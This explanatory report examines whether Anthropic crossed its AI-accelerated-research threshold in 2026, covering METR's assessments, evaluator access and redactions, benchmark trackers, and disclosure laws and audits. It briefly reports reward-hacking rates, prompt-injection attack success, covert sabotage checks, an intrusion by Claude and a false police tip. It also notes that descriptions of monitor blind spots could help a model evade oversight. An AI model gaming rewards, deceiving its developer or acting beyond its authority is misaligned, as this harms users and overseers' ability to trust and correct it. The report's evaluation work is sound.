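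In the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic calls this threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

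The threshold matters because faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps to build the next one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned to have made its AI much harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development, by the time it reached this point. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

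### Below the line, with less confidence

METR (2026) had already reviewed the relevant section of Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026 and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion that this risk was low. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about their use of AI, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the other evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

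Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company said that AI assistance had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that Anthropic held this view with less conviction than before, because models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests.

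With those tests exhausted, the judgment about the threshold depended more on the speed of progress. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5× in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By early November, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7× in the card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Measuring the speed of research with benchmark scores

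Nobody can measure the speed of AI research directly. Anthropic relies on a composite index, the AECI, which is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic plots each model's number against time, fits a line to the period before October 2025 and another to the period since, and compares their slopes:

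speed-up = index points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ index points gained per year before

If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 28.5, then by that measure one year now brings 1.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Mowshowitz says a five-point rise roughly doubles a model's chance of succeeding at a given task, but this can only be true for tasks that the older model fails at least half the time.

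The result depends on where the second line starts. In April, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, it calculated the change for more than one starting point. Growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86×) if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (about 4.3×) if it began with the later Claude Opus 4.6. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, and over so short a period one good model can make the line much steeper.

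A trend line through public models alone can also miss a recent acceleration, because companies use their newest models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. Anthropic trained three such models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### METR's assessment of 5 November

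At Anthropic's invitation, METR's staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw scores for the unreleased models, figures on computing power and training, and staff survey results, and they conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic could redact the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the 1.7× in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR's estimate included newer, unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3× or 3×.

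METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If so, AI contributed about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in speed, and would have raised the speed to roughly 1.7× on its own. Whether this counts against the threshold having been met depends on how one reads the second condition. If AI itself must double the rate of progress, 1.7× falls short. Cotra reads the condition more broadly, as requiring that progress has doubled and that AI is plausibly the reason.

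METR's baseline also differs from the one in the threshold, which compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR used the average over a fixed period. If an earlier sustained rate had been 20% above that average, a speed-up of 1.9× would shrink to about 1.6×. METR warned that Anthropic's early growth might have been unusually slow. But if AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, the baseline is too high and the true speed-up is larger.

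A second METR review, published at the same time, compared the public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had said in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. 80,000 Hours reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, which is below two by much less than the uncertainty in the measurement.

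### Is the change in slope real?

The philosopher Toby Ord read the scores differently, and 80,000 Hours regards his reading as the strongest objection. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the example above, the index gained 28.5 points in a year. If 7.5 of those points came from a jump that won't recur, the remaining 21 are 1.4 times the old rate of 15.

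AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, and that the index was only the part left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers can't check this, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports disagreement and uncertainty about the evidence within the METR team that saw it.

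METR also repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks, and some models left out. Almost every version gave a speed-up of around two, so it is unlikely that one odd test produced the result. This doesn't answer Ord's objection, because a one-off jump would show up on most benchmarks at once. Later models are better evidence on that point. Anthropic had earlier described the rise at Mythos as a one-time jump, but in the Claude Mythos 5.2 card it concluded that a lasting change of slope now fitted the scores better.

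A faster rise in scores may still exaggerate the speed of research. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming problems with a known answer, and much of a researcher's work is not easy to check. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The scores could also understate the speed of research. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not been rising much faster, although AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

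### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. In its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence and warned that people struggle with complex quantitative questions. In a trial METR ran in 2025, software developers felt faster with AI tools but took 19% longer to finish their tasks (METR's *Progress Report* (2025)). Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of the size of today's benefit, but it is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of their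 own speed.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day as before. It added that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because a count of lines ignores their quality.

Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, research might progress only twice as fast, because projects also involve waiting for experiments to run. Suppose staff work takes 55% of a project's time and waiting takes the rest. If AI makes staff 12 times as fast and experiments take as long as before, the project takes about half as long.

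Cotra makes a more detailed version of this argument. A model's capability depends on how much computing power the developer uses in training and how efficiently its methods use that power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, any speed-up in total progress has to come from research. If research used to supply two-thirds of progress and computing power one-third, doubling the total rate of progress would require research to advance 2.5 times as fast. If each had supplied half, research would have to advance three times as fast. Cotra also arrives at roughly 2.5 to 3, and widens this to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

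Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, making research two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. This is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work per day. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition of productivity, which covers meetings and thinking as well as programming. It expresses strong doubt about an earlier claim that staff had become four times as productive in that sense.

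Cotra says her figure matches the staff's twelvefold estimate surprisingly well, but stresses that it is uncertain. The match depends on her assumption that research speed grows with the square root of labour. On that assumption, making research 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times as much labour, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, it would take only 3.7 times as much, and with an exponent of 0.3 it would take 21 times as much. The calculation shows that the twofold and twelvefold figures can both be true, but doesn't confirm either.

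### Reactions to the assessment

Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. She called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, because self-reinforcing acceleration could shorten the time to far more powerful systems.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied publicly for the company. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risk METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic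 would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking.

The reply did not answer the main question of why the company did not consider the threshold met if the person responsible for the policy largely agreed with an estimate of about 2×.

### The Claude Mythos 5.2 card

Four days later, on 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the company estimated a speed-up of 1.88× (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28), but wrote that it did not believe internal use of the model was doubling the pace of its overall research.

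The estimate doesn't justify much confidence in that belief. Both Anthropic's interval and METR's wider one extend well above 2×. Anthropic also refitted the trend 100 times, and 32 of the refits gave 2× or more, so ordinary statistical uncertainty is enough to put the result on either side of the threshold. The 32% isn't quite the probability that progress has doubled, because refitting doesn't account for everything that might be wrong with the index.

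The data therefore can't establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, so the answer depends on the burden of proof. An estimate of 1.88 would not require the company to act if the rule were that its best estimate must reach 2, but it would have to act if the rule were that it must rule out a doubling, since neither interval does so. Anthropic followed the second, more cautious rule when it strengthened its biological safeguards in May 2025. Under the same rule, it would have treated Mythos 5.2 as having reached the research threshold.

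Mowshowitz argued that it had to do so, and dismissed the card's reasons for doubting the estimate as "motivated grasping at straws". He also suspected that Anthropic might have weakened the released model at AI research to stay below 2×, because METR had tested an earlier version that was better at it. He had no direct evidence of this motive, and developers change models before release for many reasons. Weakening the public version would do little to slow Anthropic's own research, because its researchers can use stronger internal models.

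Anthropic had firmer support on whether the model could do the research without people. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate the company's research, but wasn't certain. The model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Mowshowitz agreed with METR but pointed out that full automation is a much harder standard to meet than a doubling of speed.

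### The stock-market filing

Anthropic revised its position on the threshold in its S-1, the registration statement for its planned sale of shares to the public. News reports and commentators gave conflicting accounts of the filing because they described different versions.

| Date in 2026 | Version | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Late October | First public filing | AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if misused or given too much autonomy |
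| Week of 2 November | Amended filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Later update | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* covered the first version. Cotra quoted the second version on 6 November. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* added that at that stage Anthropic had not identified any current model as exceeding the threshold and was still evaluating its data. Mowshowitz quoted the third version and dated it to the day after Mythos 5.2's release.

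Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The filing is therefore formally consistent with the previous day's card, which discussed the effect of one existing model. But the policy applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling. By the time of the release, Anthropic already had index scores for a stronger internal model, so before 10 November it had evidence for expecting a doubling.

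### Which decisions the evidence changed

Anthropic's conduct shows several of the signs that evaluation informed its judgement. It set the factor of two in its policy before METR finished its work, and it gave METR access to data that could embarrass it. Within two weeks of its first public filing, it adopted the less convenient conclusion. METR's findings may have contributed to that change, but Anthropic's own forecasts, or its caution as a company that has to warn investors about its risks, may have done so too. Mowshowitz, though critical of Anthropic, credits it in *Anthropic Risk Report* with disclosing alarming information in August that it did not have to reveal.

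The August report and the Mythos 5.2 card look more like a defence of a position already taken. Anthropic maintained that it had not observed a doubling as the estimates rose from at least 1.5× to 1.7× and then to nearly 1.9×, although by November its own interval did not exclude a doubling. The public August report also gave readers a lower impression of the acceleration than Anthropic's internal data supported. None of this proves that anyone at Anthropic argued in bad faith. Someone who sincerely expects a result below 2 will find more reasons to doubt an estimate slightly above 2 than one slightly below it.

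The timing also limited what the determination could affect, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 one day before announcing that it had met the threshold and so didn't have to reconcile the release with having crossed it. The company had extended its testing of the new models in response to its chief executive's September call for a slower pace, but its research product manager, Dianne Penn, said "Pacing is not like pausing" in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

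According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in the filing that it was evaluating the implications of crossing the threshold, but did not specify what it would do in response. Stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its internal AI systems would show that the measurement had changed how the company operates. If Anthropic makes no such changes, or had already planned them for other reasons, the months of measurement will have had little effect beyond changing a sentence in the prospectus.

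## Who checks the reports and what the law requires

Anthropic's public account of its research speed differed from its private data. Outsiders know this only because the company let METR examine both, and Anthropic also decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. Other outside checks range from a few days of testing to months of work inside a company, and readers need to know the terms of a check before they rely on its result.

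### Three kinds of outside check

In a report review, an evaluator reads a developer's report and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions, as METR did for Anthropic's February risk report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version after its criticism. But the reviewer has to accept most of the figures. Much of the evidence behind the February report was private, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

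An evaluator with inside access can check figures against the company's records, interview staff and notice evidence that the report omits. But this access may not include customer data. METR now has a team inside Anthropic that can't see such data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team can check the company's tests and its staff's use of Claude, but it can't use customers' conversations to measure how often Claude misbehaves in them.

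Independent groups can test released models with little or no cooperation from the developer. They can give competing models the same tasks and publish whatever they find. But they can't examine unreleased models or the developer's logs, and they usually can't test a model without its safeguards unless the developer has released the weights for anyone to download. Their results also arrive after the public has started using the model.

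### Who controls what evaluators see and publish

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic's comments, the reviewers made small changes to the wording and method but did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto affects how much readers can learn from a series of published reviews, because if a developer can block a review and keep the reviewer from mentioning it, readers see only the reviews the developer allowed.

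METR had more freedom in its November assessment of research speed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and tell readers whether a finding depended heavily on that evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day.

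Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement for METR's team inside the company. NDTV reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. METR is in the highest and can publish unwelcome findings without Anthropic's permission. SecureBio, another independent evaluator, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

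OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. As quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee described a problem that left no written record, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them, though Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

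| Outside check | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR's November assessment | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
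| SecureBio's review for Anthropic | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |

Lack of time can limit an evaluation as much as lack of access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release, but got four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, advises that evaluators often need at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If a rushed evaluation finds no problems,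 the evaluators may have had too little time to find them.

### Protecting secrets and letting the public check

Publishing some of the evidence about risk would be dangerous or would help competitors. Anthropic gave both reasons for its November redactions. For example, if a particular training technique explains why models are improving faster, an outsider may need to know the technique to check the explanation, but a competitor could copy it if it were published.

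This secrecy makes it harder for readers to judge METR's conclusions. Infobae reports that METR acknowledges the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust METR's skill in weighing it as well as its honesty.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers shouldn't have to do this. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to choose a friendly one. Developers could also learn from each other's safety work, since social and legal obstacles make it difficult for competitors to share details privately.

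Anthropic's objection is stronger for evidence about how to build more capable models than for evidence about how to control them. If a rival copies a better method of monitoring AI agents, the public probably benefits. Some details about safeguards also need protection, because a description of what a monitor misses could help a model or an attacker get past it. But a developer can usually publish the numbers while keeping the technique secret. If the numbers are sensitive too, a second evaluator could examine the same evidence without seeing the first evaluator's conclusion, and readers would learn whether the two agreed.

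### Who pays and who chooses

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. It is funded by donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR states on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them, and it has acknowledged that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and NPR reports that people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

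Accenture, which Anthropic appointed as an evaluator in September, has a more direct commercial interest. The consulting firm also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. Neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release.

Such ties don't prove that an evaluator has softened its findings, and METR has twice published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. Qualified people without connections to the industry are also hard to find. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. A larger problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next invitation has a reason to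 avoid offending that developer, even if it is never paid.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publicly compares models on 17 benchmarks, so the choice of tests isn't left to each developer. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without properly completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, according to iAfrica. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%.

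A developer can't hide a poor result here by reporting a different metric, and readers can compare companies tested under the same rules. But some of the smaller differences may mean little, because the reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario, though the gap between the Claude models and Grok 4.7 is much too large for that.

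The tracker also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. A company can use these figures to help choose a model for reading emails from strangers, but not to estimate how many attacks to expect or how much damage they would do. An attacker could also make more than 15 attempts. If sets of 15 attempts succeeded independently at the same rate, at least one of ten sets would succeed against Gemini 4 Argon about 21% of the time.

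All these figures are test results. Gray Swan chose the metrics instead of the developers, who may now train their models to do well on its benchmarks. Gray Swan also sells security testing and protection for AI systems, so it may gain customers when its tests reveal weaknesses. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the board's safety and security committee. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it is also releasing 12 new benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia. Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection is some evidence that Gray Swan did not favour that company. The best protection against bias would be for another group to repeat the tests, particularly those on which OpenAI came first.

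### What the laws and the accord require

Laws now require some reporting from AI developers. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments in 2026, follows it closely. The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that may pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the EU rules. The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary.

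| Text | Test results | Incident reports | Outside audit | Outcome rates | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers must publish summaries with each new model | To the state, normally within 15 days of discovery | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers must publish summaries | To the state, within 72 hours | Not required | No | 1 January 2027 |
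| EU AI Act | To the regulator on request | Serious incidents, for models with systemic risk | Not required | No | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | To the regulator, in a report on each model with systemic risk | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators must test the model, with exceptions | No | Voluntary, from August 2025 |
| White House accord | No publication duty reported | None reported | Companies pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator | None reported | 29 September 2026 |

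NPR reported shortly after the accord that no law yet required third-party evaluation. That statement is worth checking against the text of Illinois's SB 315, a bill aimed at independent audits of large developers, including when any audit duty begins. An audit requirement would not by itself produce outcome rates, because auditors can examine only the records a developer keeps.

None of the texts in the table is known to require a developer to publish how often people are harmed through its models. The California and New York laws require summaries of risk assessments, but developers choose most of the tests. The EU rules let regulators see more information than the public can. The EU code also calls for monitoring after release, but it doesn't specify a set of rates that every developer must report.

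Incident reports cover some outcomes, but the definitions exclude a lot of harm. California's definition covers only death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its developer that materially increases such a risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify, and neither would one person's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The EU's broader definition includes incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, although it can be very hard to show that a chatbot contributed.

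The deadlines do little to speed up the reporting of incidents that a developer has not noticed. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took seven months to discover an intrusion by Claude, which it found in August and disclosed publicly in September. A similar deadline could have shortened only the wait between discovery and disclosure, and only if the incident had qualified and the state had passed the information on.

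From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. A separate state law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts could help regulators spot changes, but they aren't outcome rates because they don't include the number of users at risk or what happened to users after a referral.

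### Would audits help?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. He told NPR that companies currently have "all the bargaining power". The non-profit Fathom has promoted legislation for independent verification organisations that would check developers' work. If the law set the rules, evaluators would have less need to accept whatever terms a company offered.

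Cotra doubts that auditors can yet do much by verifying developers' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. An auditor could check whether Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and could read a sample to estimate how many incidents the search missed. Verifying that the risk from misalignment is "low" is much harder, because nobody has agreed what counts as low or how to measure it. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish new evidence. The two approaches are compatible, since investigations can reveal which figures are worth auditing every year.

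Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed audit cards in *Audit Cards* (2025) to help readers judge the quality of an audit. They found that most existing evaluation reports omitted important details, including conflicts of interest and the auditor's level of access. Each card would describe the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, its methods, the access and resources available, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and how others could review the work. STREAM already calls for comparable details about chemical and biological benchmarks. Such details are useful, as the AEF-1 disclosure of SecureBio's four-day test shows. But even if a card shows that an auditor had too little time, companies may go on allowing four days if customers and regulators don't react.

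Audits can also become a formality. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of the work those systems are supposed to control. The organisation then learns to produce the paperwork auditors want. Someone auditing an AI developer might confirm that it ran every test in its safety framework and recorded the scores correctly, without checking whether the tests predict harm. The developer could then advertise an audited score that predicts outcomes no better than an unaudited one.

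Small teams may be especially likely to give false reassurance. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who doubts that METR's six people can audit a company of Anthropic's size. Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to find real problems only in the areas they have time to examine. His criticism is fair if readers treat the team's work as an audit of the whole company, but six people can still answer a narrow question well, such as whether a published incident rate matches the logs.

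Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid strongly affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers changed the rules for a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

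Governments could copy much of this for AI. They could collect fees from developers, assign qualified auditors at random and have a second team rerun a sample of tests or reread a sample of transcripts. Random assignment would be difficult at first because there are few qualified evaluators. Inspectors in Gujarat could also measure chimney emissions, whereas an AI auditor who checks only refusal rates has no comparable measurement of harm. Rates of unauthorised actions by AI agents would be a closer measure.
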